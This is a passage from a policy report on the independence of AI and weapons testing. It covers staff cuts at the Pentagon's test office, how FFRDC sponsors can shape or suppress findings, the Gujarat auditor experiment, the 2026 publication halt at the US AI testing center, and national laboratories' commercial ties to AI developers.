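Even with the shorter list, each remaining employee had more to do. In January 2026 the office had 173 programs and 45 civilian positions, or 3.8 programs per position, up from 3.0 if it previously had 89 positions and 2.1 if it had 126. That is an increase of between 30 and 80 percent, before allowing for any lost help from contractors.

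The staff told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Their interest in their own office's survival calls for some caution about this warning, but the position and program counts support it. GAO also found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) points out that GAO found a greater risk but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops undetected. The lack of a confirmed case offers limited reassurance, because an office that reviews fewer programs will also find fewer faults.

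GAO was also concerned about the *middle tier of acquisition*, a purchasing route that skips some of the usual steps. Congress gave the test office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programs, and by February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110. Staff there worried that the services could use the route to avoid operational tests. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of them.

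### Oversight of AI since the cuts

There is no public count of how many AI systems lost the test office's oversight. The office divides its staff mostly by type of warfare, and GAO's breakdown shows no separate AI team. GAO didn't set out to examine AI, but its general findings still apply to AI systems. A War on the Rocks (2025) article on the cuts warned against learning too late that "AI guidance fails under enemy jamming". GAO's interviews pointed to gaps in the office's expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming.

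The director also sets policy for operational testing, and the office's 2023 strategy plan called for updated guidance on AI. The AI testing manual that followed left out generative AI, and a smaller staff will probably take longer to fill that gap.

Besides the cross-functional team for assessing models, the fiscal 2026 defense act also requires a policy framework for evaluating, adopting and governing AI. The House Armed Services Committee's *The FY26 NDAA* lists the framework under the heading "Accelerates Safe, Mission-Driven AI Adoption". The framework could produce better tests, but if the officials responsible for adoption also run the evaluations, they will have the same conflict of interest as the Air Force in the airbase example.

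### The annual reports

On July 30, 2026, the test office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports to people with a military access card. The department argued that adversaries could use AI to combine details from the reports into profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026).

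The concern is plausible, since one report might show that a radar struggles in rain and another might show where the military uses it. But anyone could have copied the reports before July, and the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has published an archive of them (POGO (2026)). The restriction will hide future reports much more effectively than old ones.

The law is less clear than critics suggest on whether the Pentagon must publish its weapons testing reports online. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes a legal obligation to do so, but Section 139 doesn't mention a website. It requires the director to give Congress a version that needs no "safeguarding or dissemination controls", which Congress can still receive and release. Until Congress releases it, a company or university that wants to know how a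 military AI system performed will have less independent evidence than before.

### Should testers work close to the program?

People who want testers to work closely with a program also have good evidence. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) examined testing policies and eight weapons programs. Officials from nearly half of the programs hadn't asked testers for advice when planning how to buy the system. Air Force testers described cases in which getting data and models from a contractor took an extra year of negotiation. They also said that test teams traditionally withheld their findings until they had signed the final report, which delayed repairs.

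Early involvement is especially useful for AI because testers need the contract to give them access to the vendor's training data. If a tester joins the airbase project after the Air Force has signed the contract, the vendor may be entitled to refuse access. A tester who joins earlier could also try a prototype at the base for a week, discover that it mistakes geese for drones, and have the vendor fix the fault before it becomes expensive.

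A tester who helps design a system may become attached to the result. For example, if she recommended a change that stopped false alarms, she may be slow to notice that it also made the software miss small drones. A second tester who had no part in the design should run or review the final trial. Section 139 supports this division because it lets the director advise on developmental testing but bars the director from being responsible for it.

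GAO's two audits are compatible with this arrangement. The first found that programs brought testers in too late, and the second found that the independent office had too few people to check the results. Neither measured whether programs whose testers are more independent end up with better weapons, so the case for separation still depends partly on reasoning about incentives. The first audit also found that programs often begin with unrealistic plans and that testing reveals the resulting problems late, which undercuts the idea that testers are the main cause of delay.

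In November 2025 Hegseth defended a wider overhaul of defense buying by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This makes sense if the extra risk is wasting money on a prototype that fails early, but less sense if nobody finds a fault before fielding, because the airmen who use the drone software then bear the risk. In a memorandum that month, he told the department to reduce test oversight and streamline requirements, but the memorandum came too late for GAO to assess.

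The December audit made 13 recommendations, most of them about involving testers earlier, testing in repeated cycles and getting regular feedback from users. The Defense Department fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to Warren's letter, the department had carried out none of them by August 2026.

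## How sponsors can influence findings

Cutting the operational test office's staff left fewer people to produce new test results, though it didn't change any existing ones. An agency that sponsors an FFRDC can similarly influence what the center finds, or who hears about it, without asking anyone to write something false.

In the earlier example, MITRE's Center for Enterprise Modernization tests the Treasury's model for choosing tax returns to audit. Suppose the model selects 1,000 returns and auditors find unpaid tax in 620 of them, compared with 500 under the current method. Small farms filed 120 of those returns, and only 30 of those farms owe anything. The model is therefore right for 25 percent of the small farms it picks and 67 percent of the other filers.

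### From the question to the next contract

The Treasury could ask only whether the model finds unpaid tax more often than the current method does. MITRE would truthfully answer that it does, 62 percent of the time compared with 50 percent. An FFRDC does much of its work under *task orders*, in which the sponsor describes a job, its schedule and its price, so the sponsor normally writes the question. The center's engineers often help write it, and after years with the Treasury they might suggest looking at farms. But they can't spend the Treasury's money on a question it has declined to pay for.

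If a sponsor pays for too small a test, the test can miss a problem even though no one meant to hide it. If the Treasury paid for a test of only 40 selected returns, about five would come from farms. If one of those five owed tax, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of farm returns owing tax would run from less than 1 percent to 72 percent, which is too wide for the engineers to tell whether the model was worse at judging farms. The Treasury could also leave farms out because their returns are in an older database. The FFRDC rules allow a center unusual access to government data, but the sponsor runs the databases and decides when to open them.

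Sponsors usually review a report in draft because it may contain taxpayers' names or a mistake about how the audit office works. But the agency can also send back a report it thinks doesn't meet the task order, and the center wants its work accepted. After a few rounds of comments, "the model is wrong about three of every four farms it selects" could become "accuracy varies by type of taxpayer", which is also true but less specific, with the numbers in an appendix. An inspector general could later see what had changed if the center kept its drafts and the agency's comments, but the FFRDC rules don't require the center to keep them.

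The Treasury can also order less work the next year, because the sponsoring agreement doesn't have to guarantee any particular amount. For Defense Department centers, Congress also caps the staff time that the department may buy, and the department divides the total among them. A manager with 12 people testing AI knows that they will need another task order next October, so the sponsor can influence her without making a threat.

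A sponsor annoyed by one report is more likely to drop a task than to decline to renew the center's whole agreement. An agency that closes a center loses engineers who know its systems and has to find someone else to do the work. Dropping a task is also harder for outsiders to detect, since agencies change their tasks every year for ordinary reasons.

### Who approves publication

At MITRE, whether findings can be released depends mostly on who paid for the work. A standard clause in Defense Department contracts bars a contractor from releasing unclassified information about its work without the contracting officer's written approval, which the contractor must request at least 10 business days before release. The clause exempts information that is already public and some basic research.

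Civilian agencies such as the Treasury often use a clause that lets a contractor publish the data it produces unless the contract says otherwise, so an agency that wants a veto over publication can write one into the contract. MITRE also reviews papers itself before releasing them.

A national laboratory's own reviewers approve most of its papers. They check for classified information, technology under export controls, inventions that need a patent, and partners' confidential information. The laboratory then sends its unclassified reports to the Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information, which makes them available to the public. A Los Alamos biologist doesn't normally need approval from Washington to publish a journal article, but the office that funded her work can ask to see it before publication, and her employer depends on the department for its contract.

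| Work | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|
| MITRE test for the Defense Department | The contracting officer |
| MITRE test for a civilian agency | The agency, if the contract reserves that right |
| MITRE's own research | Mainly MITRE |
| National laboratory research | The laboratory's reviewers, and in practice the funding office |
| Laboratory research with a company under a CRADA | Also the company, to protect its confidential information |

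The last row matters for AI because developers supply the models. Under a CRADA, the parties can agree to keep commercially valuable results of the joint work confidential for up to five years, by which time the model would be obsolete.

A sponsor can mislead readers more by choosing which reports to release than by editing any one of them. Suppose a department orders tests of 20 AI products, half of which do well, and publishes only the ten good results. Every report is accurate, but readers see ten successes out of ten. If the department also published a list of the tests it had ordered, even without results, readers would at least know that ten reports were missing.

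### JASON and the vulnerability catalogue

JASON, a group of several dozen scientists, mainly from universities, has advised the government on defense and other technical problems since 1960. Other agencies also ordered studies through its Pentagon contract, which MITRE managed. On March 28, 2019, the Pentagon told MITRE to wind up the work by April 30. It said that its needs had changed and that the decision made economic sense. The public found out on April 9, when Representative Jim Cooper raised the matter at a House hearing.

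JASON survived because it had other customers. Within weeks, the NNSA, which wanted the group's advice on nuclear weapons, arranged to take over the contract. Congress then directed the Pentagon, in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, to seek a new contract for JASON's studies, this time through its acquisition office.

JASON had a history of criticizing weapons projects, so some observers suspected that the decision was a punishment. No public evidence ties it to a particular study. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether "our needs have changed" describes a sensible saving or a punishment, which is part of the problem.

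MITRE also runs the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which CISA funds. The program is a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw a number, so that different organizations can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. It dates from 1999 and grew by about 40,000 entries in 2024.

On April 15, 2025, Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice president, warned the board of the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program that MITRE's contract to run it would expire the next day. Security specialists protested, and CISA used an option in the contract to extend it for 11 months, so the service continued without a break. Some board members announced a foundation meant to end the program's reliance on a single government sponsor.

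Nobody has shown that CISA objected to anything in the catalogue. The episode is evidence of how dependent a center can be on one agency, even when the work is popular and the agency does not object to it. Thousands of companies use the catalogue every day and noticed the threat within hours. Most AI tests lack that advantage, and few people would notice if an agency stopped paying for an evaluation it had never published.

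### Unwelcome reports

In 2014, after a scandal over hidden waiting times at veterans' hospitals, Congress ordered an independent assessment of the veterans' health system. The Department of Veterans Affairs hired the CMS Alliance to Modernize Healthcare, one of MITRE's FFRDCs, to lead it. The report, delivered in September 2015, described a growing bureaucracy, problems with leadership and staffing, and building costs that the department couldn't sustain.

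MITRE had business to lose, because the department was paying for the assessment and co-sponsored another MITRE center. But the law gave MITRE unusual protection. It listed the subjects to examine, required that the report go to Congress as well as the department, and required the department to publish it, so the department couldn't easily have narrowed the assessment or withheld the findings. The department still co-sponsors the other MITRE center.

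RAND had no law of this kind to protect it when it published a report that was awkward for the Air Force. Project AIR FORCE, an FFRDC that RAND operates for the service, released *Do Joint Fighter Programs Save Money?* in 2013. The report concluded that aircraft programs shared by several services hadn't historically saved money overall, and that the F-35 fighter wasn't on course to do so either. The Air Force, which planned to buy more than 1,700 F-35s, kept buying them, and RAND still operates the center.

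This is good evidence that a sponsor can tolerate criticism, but this criticism was fairly easy to tolerate. The program was too far along for one report to stop it. The study also blamed the practice of sharing aircraft between services, and some Air Force officers would have preferred a fighter of their own anyway.

In the summer of 2018, researchers at what was then called the National Renewable Energy Laboratory presented early results from a study on the value of stronger links between the eastern and western power grids. According to a 2020 investigation by *The Atlantic* and InvestigateWest, Energy Department officials objected, and the laboratory then held the study back. It released a version of the paper in October 2020, two months after the investigation appeared. The paper found that the benefits of stronger links could be up to 2.9 times their cost.

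The department already had a scientific integrity policy that barred officials from telling researchers to change their findings. Such a policy offers less protection against delay, because delaying a paper doesn't change its findings. A two-year delay might not matter much for a power line that takes ten years to build, but it would leave an evaluation of an AI model with mainly historical value.

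These cases can't show how often sponsors suppress reports. The successful suppressions are the ones that outsiders are least likely to know about.

### The auditors of Gujarat

Nobody has run an experiment on how sponsorship affects FFRDCs, but economists have run one on pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Many factories there had to hire an outside auditor every year, and each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee.

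Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to try an alternative. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. In one group, 240 factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233:

- the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random;
- a central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee;
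- engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

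Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported much more honestly under the new one, so a few dishonest auditors can't explain the difference. But the experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

In AI, the closest match is a developer that hires its own evaluator. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation firms, but Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* points out that the companies can limit these firms' access or drop them. The Treasury example is also fairly close, because the Treasury picks the tester, pays for the test and would be embarrassed by a bad result. The comparison is weaker when a national laboratory tests a company's model for the government, because the company neither chooses nor pays the tester, although it decides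 whether to hand over the model.

An FFRDC's engineers also have weaker incentives to cheat than the Gujarat auditors did. They draw salaries and usually work under long contracts, while the auditors competed for small fees and could lose a client over one honest reading. It would therefore be wrong to expect a gap close to the one between 7 and 59 percent. But the experiment does show that professionals can skew their results on a large scale when the customer prefers a particular answer and nobody checks.

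Random assignment would be hard to copy because few FFRDCs can test a model for nuclear risks, whereas Gujarat had many auditors who could measure smoke. Repeat measurements would be easier to copy. If a sponsor had softened ten of 40 evaluations, a second laboratory that repeated four of the 40, chosen at random, would have a 70 percent chance of including at least one of the softened ones. If it repeated ten, the chance would be 96 percent. The second laboratory would still need access to the same version of the model, and a different sponsor would have to pay for its work.

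### CAISSI in 2026

CAISSI is a useful comparison because it tests the same kinds of models from inside the government. Its staff work directly for the Commerce Department rather than for a contractor. Over 2026, the White House and the department influenced it in several of the ways a sponsor can influence an FFRDC, sometimes much faster than a sponsor could.

In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of the center, then called CAISI. The White House had him removed four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that officials acted after realizing he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. It is reasonable to object to a developer's former employee running tests of its models, but officials should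 have raised that objection before hiring him.

His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned after three months, and the administration didn't explain why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting director of the center as well, and CAISSI still had no permanent director in early November.

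*The Wall Street Journal* reported the halt in publication in June, in an article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Its unnamed sources said that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. The center could continue testing models and working with other agencies. White House officials had also told it to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

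The newspaper's sources disagreed about the motive. The stated reason for the halt was to let the agencies carry out the order. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing, and were annoyed that the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. Both explanations could be right. But in November the Associated Press reported that CAISI still wasn't publishing its research, even though the White House had finished its testing framework at the beginning of August.

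The center's published assessments had already become less useful for judging American models. In late 2024, the center (then under its original name) and its British counterpart published joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. The assessments NDTV mentions cover two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. NDTV doesn't date them, so they don't show whether the center published anything after the June order.

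The halt didn't cover everything. On October 16, CAISI issued incident practices it had written with the NSA and CISA, according to ExecutiveGov. On November 24, NIST published the center's draft guidance on uplift studies.

These publications are useful, but they can't replace the assessments. An assessment can reveal that a particular model helped testers break into a power company, while guidance explains how developers should test models and doesn't threaten any developer's sales. DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that the center helped develop, produced results about models, but Scale AI published them and could decide what to include.

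The new federal testing framework may not fill the gap. It doesn't require the government or developers to publish the results of a review or disclose that it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

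Developers can publish a tester's findings themselves. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. The British testers may have found more, or CAISI may have privately reported findings that the companies left out.

### Money and the move toward the White House

According to Transformer, CAISSI had about $15 million to spend in 2026, made up of its regular $10 million and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The British institute has $80 million to $90 million a year and more than three times the staff. Some comparisons put its budget at eight times CAISSI's and others at almost six times, probably because only some count the loan.

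In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, according to a Reuters summary, carried by CNA, of reporting by The Information. A senior Commerce official said that Secretary Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the center. If so, they had a say in running it by about April, well before the order to stop publishing.

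In November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement. Two former officials said the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Neither account includes an example of an altered finding.

Supporters of the move argue that a tester needs someone powerful to listen to it. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leaders to be closer to the people who decide AI policy. Other supporters hope the move will bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

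The events of June support the first part of this argument. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export controls took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. But the evaluations had little effect on the decision, which senior officials and business leaders fought over, according to Transformer. Even an independent tester is of little use to officials who ignore it. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate reports of software flaws, and NDTV noted that CAISI wasn't among the participants.

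The chief technology officer of Britain's AI institute advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute's findings still appear in developers' reports. Access to a head of government therefore doesn't have to end publication. Publication may depend on whether officials use that access to hear results or to decide who else hears them.

In November, CAISSI's annual allocation was still $10 million, although OpenAI had been urging the government since June to give the center more resources and duties. OpenAI may sincerely value good testing, but a developer could also prefer the Commerce Department to intelligence agencies that might delay its products.

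Closeness to particular officials can also end quickly. The White House replaced Cairncross in November, and one person familiar with the decision said he lacked the credentials for the job, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over temporarily while the Senate considered a permanent successor. Cairncross was one of the two officials CAISSI's leaders were supposed to report to, and he was gone within six weeks of the plan becoming public. If his duties passed to Clayton, an intelligence chief would be helping to run a civilian testing center.

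### Would an FFRDC have been better protected?

An FFRDC would probably have kept its director for longer. The operating contractor appoints the head of a center, so the White House would have had to get the sponsor to press MITRE or a university. Sponsors do have plenty of influence over such appointments. Energy Department contracts, for example, typically require the department's approval for changes in a laboratory's top managers. But replacing a director takes negotiation, which would have been hard to finish in four days and which more people would have witnessed.

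The White House would also have found it harder to take direct control of the staff, because federal rules generally prevent officials from supervising a contractor's employees as if they were government staff. Officials could still have chosen the questions and read the drafts.

An FFRDC would have had little more freedom to publish, and a Defense Department center might have had less. The center would have had no general right to publish, and a contracting officer could have refused permission in a short letter. Outsiders might also have taken longer to find out, because the Freedom of Information Act covers an agency's records but often not papers that only a contractor holds.

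A center's main advantage is that it can pay for some research itself, as MITRE did with OCCULT and Los Alamos did with its biology pilot. However, OCCULT's published results covered models that were already available, and OpenAI chose to supply the models for the Los Alamos study. A center that wants to test an unreleased model still needs an agreement with the developer, and that agreement may restrict what the center can publish.

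JASON and the vulnerability catalogue show that an FFRDC's operator can lose a project with a few weeks' notice or less. CAISSI's $10 million in funding is small but looks steadier. A large center can absorb the loss of one contract more easily because it has other customers, but its AI testing team could still lose its funding.

FFRDC status would therefore have protected CAISSI's staff better than its findings. The veterans' health assessment had stronger protection than either kind of organization normally has, because Congress had decided in advance what the testers would examine and that the report would be public. No comparable law requires the government to publish its tests of frontier AI models.

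## Contractor staff and commercial ties to AI developers

FFRDC staff work for a contractor, which gives them some protection from political pressure. This arrangement also lets a national laboratory hire people whom a federal agency would struggle to recruit, and makes it easier for the laboratory to work closely with the companies whose models it may have to test.

### Hiring and pay outside the civil service

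The Energy Department's own technology office had trouble hiring software developers in early 2026. It was recruiting through Tech Force, a government program that brings in technologists for two-year terms, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department taps Tech Force for development skills*. The office had wanted ten developers, but because its budget was tight it sought only two, a software engineer and a data scientist. More than 100 people applied for the first job and about 175 for the second. The office was still waiting for a certified specialist to approve the job description, which had to happen before it could fill either position.

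A laboratory's operating contractor writes its own job descriptions and sets salaries within a pay plan that the Energy Department approves. It can also offer a career instead of a two-year term, which matters most for work that requires a security clearance, because a new physicist may wait many months to be cleared. A laboratory that already employs cleared physicists can start testing a model for nuclear risks when it receives the model, while an agency that had to hire them first might still be waiting for their clearances when the developer released the model.

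Contractors can pay more than the general civil service scale, which stopped at $195,200 a year in 2025, but they can't match AI developers. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. The gap probably does little harm to testing AI for nuclear risks, because few companies need weapons physicists. It does more harm when laboratories try to hire engineers who can get the best performance out of a language model, because every AI developer wants them too.

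The government pays for this flexibility, since it normally covers the contractor's salaries, benefits, buildings and managers, and often a fee. Suppose each member of a 12-person AI testing team costs the sponsor $400,000 a year in total. The team then costs $4.8 million a year, and losing one $2 million task order would remove funding for five of the 12.

In 2025, after agencies canceled more than $28 million of its contracts, MITRE announced 442 layoffs at its headquarters in McLean, where it also has its AI assurance laboratory. There is no public figure for how many of those laid off worked on AI. Cuts to the operational test office that spring affected civil servants too. But outsiders can follow cuts at an agency more easily, because Congress can question its officials and most federal salaries are public. MITRE's tax filings disclose what its top executives earn, but not how many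 people test AI.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade by combining AI with the national laboratories' supercomputers and data. On December 18 the Department of Energy signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organizations. Each either had answered a request for information or already had related projects with the department and its laboratories. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists chipmakers, cloud companies and five developers of frontier models: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

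By May 2026, CAISI had testing agreements with these same five developers, so when it asks a national laboratory to help test one of their models, the laboratory's sponsor is also the developer's partner.

The memorandums mostly express intentions, but companies have since committed money and services. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from members of the Genesis Mission Consortium, including computing credits, access to models, expertise and direct funding. That is several times the $173 million that businesses supplied to all FFRDCs in fiscal year 2020. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the department didn't give a timetable for the commitments or break them down by type, and a computing credit costs a cloud company less than its list price. Still, companies could soon become much more important to the laboratories.

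AI developers and the laboratories both have good reasons to work together. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* explains that developers are running short of high-quality training data, while the laboratories have decades of scientific records and can produce new data by simulating processes such as nuclear reactions. Congress provided $150 million through 2026 for laboratories and industry to build models for science. The companies also want customers, and FedScoop reported that OpenAI's vice president for science, Kevin Weil, met department officials because the company wanted more laboratory researchers to use its models.

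The consortium could affect testing more directly through its working groups, one of which covers the development and validation of AI models. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes the groups as "member-driven", so a developer could help write the methods that laboratories later use to judge its models. Developers know a lot about validation and should be consulted, but a laboratory should have someone outside the group check any method it produces before using that method in a safety test.

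A sponsor worried about one laboratory's ties to a developer can give the test to another laboratory. This helps less now that all 17 national laboratories belong to the consortium. It still has some value, because a laboratory that has only joined the consortium has less to lose than one whose scientists use the developer's model every day.

### Cheap access and dependence

Lawrence Livermore has some of the closest ties. In July 2025 it extended access to Claude to its whole staff of about 10,000, according to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise*. A few weeks earlier it had begun a pilot of xAI's Grok for answering general questions and summarizing information. FedScoop's *An Energy Department-run national lab is piloting xAI’s Grok* reported in early 2026 that when the Energy Department listed the pilot in its inventory of AI uses, pre-deployment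 testing and an impact assessment were still in progress. The laboratory that runs Mjölnir had been using a commercial model for months before these checks were complete. Summarizing documents is a low-risk use, and a pilot is partly a test in itself, but pre-deployment testing is less likely to stop people from using a product if it ends after they have started.

Low prices make it easy for federal agencies to start using commercial AI models. Agencies could get Grok for 42 cents per organization, and Anthropic offered Claude for $1. Anthropic's offer was due to expire on October 31, 2026. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* describes its replacement, a 40 percent discount on usage-based prices.

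An agency that relies on one developer's model may find it hard to leave. The Department of Health and Human Services planned to give Anthropic an interim contract without competition, saying that only Claude could meet its needs. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, said in FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* that this looked like an admission of dependence. No laboratory has made the same admission. But if 10,000 people at Livermore rely on a model to write code and search documents, a colleague who finds a serious flaw in it will know that reporting it could disrupt their work.

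The department is aware of the risk and now wants several suppliers. Its generative AI tools, called Joulix, originally used only Google's Gemini. An official estimated that Joulix had saved employees about 225,000 hours for an investment of perhaps $750,000, or a little over $3 per hour saved. At that price, few managers would welcome a test result that gave them reason to stop using it.

The government's quarrel with Anthropic pushed the Energy Department toward more suppliers. It also showed that a sponsor can have a motive to be too hard on a developer. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Trump told all agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Energy Department then reviewed its contracts with Anthropic, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem,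 2026). Trump's order put the joint work on nuclear safeguards in doubt over an unrelated dispute.

The department kept Claude after a court order paused the phase-out, and by July three laboratories (Livermore, Idaho and Pacific Northwest) were trying the model for coding. The department's chief information officer said "Claude … everybody wants it" in FedScoop's *Energy IT shop not interested in Grok, Perplexity*. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reported that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products and that in September a federal appeals court upheld its right to exclude them. A laboratory that tested Claude in those months would have done so while its users wanted the model, the president wanted it removed and the department was waiting for the courts.

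### The scientists' session of February 2025

On February 28, 2025, scientists at nine national laboratories spent the day trying models from OpenAI and Anthropic on problems from their own work. The organizers called it the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session, but OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”* counts about 1,500 scientists. It also counts more than 4,000 research questions and more than 20,000 prompts, or about 13 prompts per scientist and five per question.

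The organizers described the day as both an evaluation and a step toward adoption. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *National labs, industry host ‘jam session’ to test AI models* says that participants came to "systematically evaluate" the models and that the results would help design benchmarks. It also presents such partnerships as a chance to improve American companies' models and "broadly deploy" them at laboratories and universities.

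The rules are more revealing than the stated aims. Argonne National Laboratory's *1000-Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025) sets out what would happen to the record of the day:

1. The scientists saved their prompts, the models' answers and their own notes, and could remove anything they had entered by mistake.
2. Laboratory leaders checked the combined record for sensitive information.
3. Each developer reviewed the sessions that used its models and flagged anything that "should be removed or redacted".
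4. The laboratories and the developers could then use the record for research, evaluation and training new models.
5. The laboratories and developers had to review any publication, which could not link results to a particular model unless all the participating developers agreed.

The third rule doesn't limit a developer's reasons for flagging something, so a company could ask to remove an embarrassing failure as well as a trade secret. The fifth lets either developer block publication of a comparison, even if the other wants it published. These are reasonable terms for a joint research project, but an independent evaluator would not normally accept them. The fourth rule also creates a problem for later tests. If Oak Ridge turned 400 of the questions into a benchmark, a developer might already have trained its model on the record that contains them.

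The design wouldn't have supported a ranking anyway, because participants chose their own problems. One person's model wrote code for particle physics while another's worked on gas pipelines. An OpenAI employee was at Brookhaven to help people use the models. This was good training, but it makes the results a poor guide to what scientists could do without that help.

The scientists were nevertheless free to criticize the models in public. *It's Time to Jam*, an article by Plata and Yazak for Brookhaven's website, quotes several of them. Paul Baity got working physics code only after spending most of the day fixing errors, and he thought that prompting the model for a moderately complex task probably took as long as doing the work himself. Kuan-Chieh Hsu didn't accomplish what he set out to do, though he found the model very good at summarizing. Chuntian Cao's model gave reasonable answers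 about known physics but didn't solve her unsolved problem. Others were happier, such as Russell Bent at Los Alamos, who got code for modeling natural gas systems that he could use directly.

The session was therefore mainly a step toward adoption, and it also produced some honest observations. It was hardly a safety evaluation, because the scientists were mostly finding out whether the models were useful to them rather than whether the models could help someone do harm.

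### Los Alamos and OpenAI

Los Alamos both uses OpenAI's models and tests them. In July 2024 the two organizations announced the project that led to the biology pilot, and that October the laboratory published a report on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer. By August Venado had moved to a classified network and was running a later model, o3, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

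| Role | Who fills it |
|---|---|
| Pays for the laboratory | The Energy Department, through the NNSA |
| Employs the staff | Triad National Security, the operating contractor |
| Put the model on Venado | OpenAI, working with Microsoft |
| Uses the model on Venado | Researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia |
| Paid for the biology pilot | Los Alamos, from its own research program |
| Supplied models and technical help for the pilot | OpenAI |

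In this arrangement, the government pays for the laboratory and OpenAI contributes access and expertise. No price for the model on Venado appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is a supplier, a donor or something in between. If OpenAI charges the normal price, the laboratory can complain as any customer would, but if it charges little or nothing, it could withdraw a benefit that the laboratory would struggle to replace.

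The safeguards include the FFRDC rules on conflicts and disclosure and the Energy Department's procedures for joint research. The biology pilot's design and its published results for each participant also make it hard to slant a finding unnoticed. But OpenAI decided which models the researchers could use, and none of these safeguards requires a laboratory to separate the people who test a company's models from those who depend on them.

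The Venado arrangement may also make testing more independent. The model runs on the laboratory's own machine, on a closed network, so a physicist could ask about a weapon without OpenAI reading the conversation. This advantage depends on whether the agreement with OpenAI allows the laboratory to run safety tests on that copy and report the results.

The three weapons laboratories are also building their own model. Each laboratory keeps its data on site while they train one shared model across all three, a method called federated learning. So far they have a prototype. Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia, who leads the work, said in insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* (2025) that commercial models "often fall short" on questions related to the NNSA's work. Having their own model could make the laboratories less dependent on developers for daily work, but it wouldn't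 help them find out what OpenAI's next model can do.

### Staff who change sides

People also move between testers and developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, and Collin Burns left Anthropic in 2026 to lead the center, a job he held for four days. Both cases involve a federal office, and there is no public count of laboratory or MITRE staff who have left for AI companies, although the pay gap suggests that some will.

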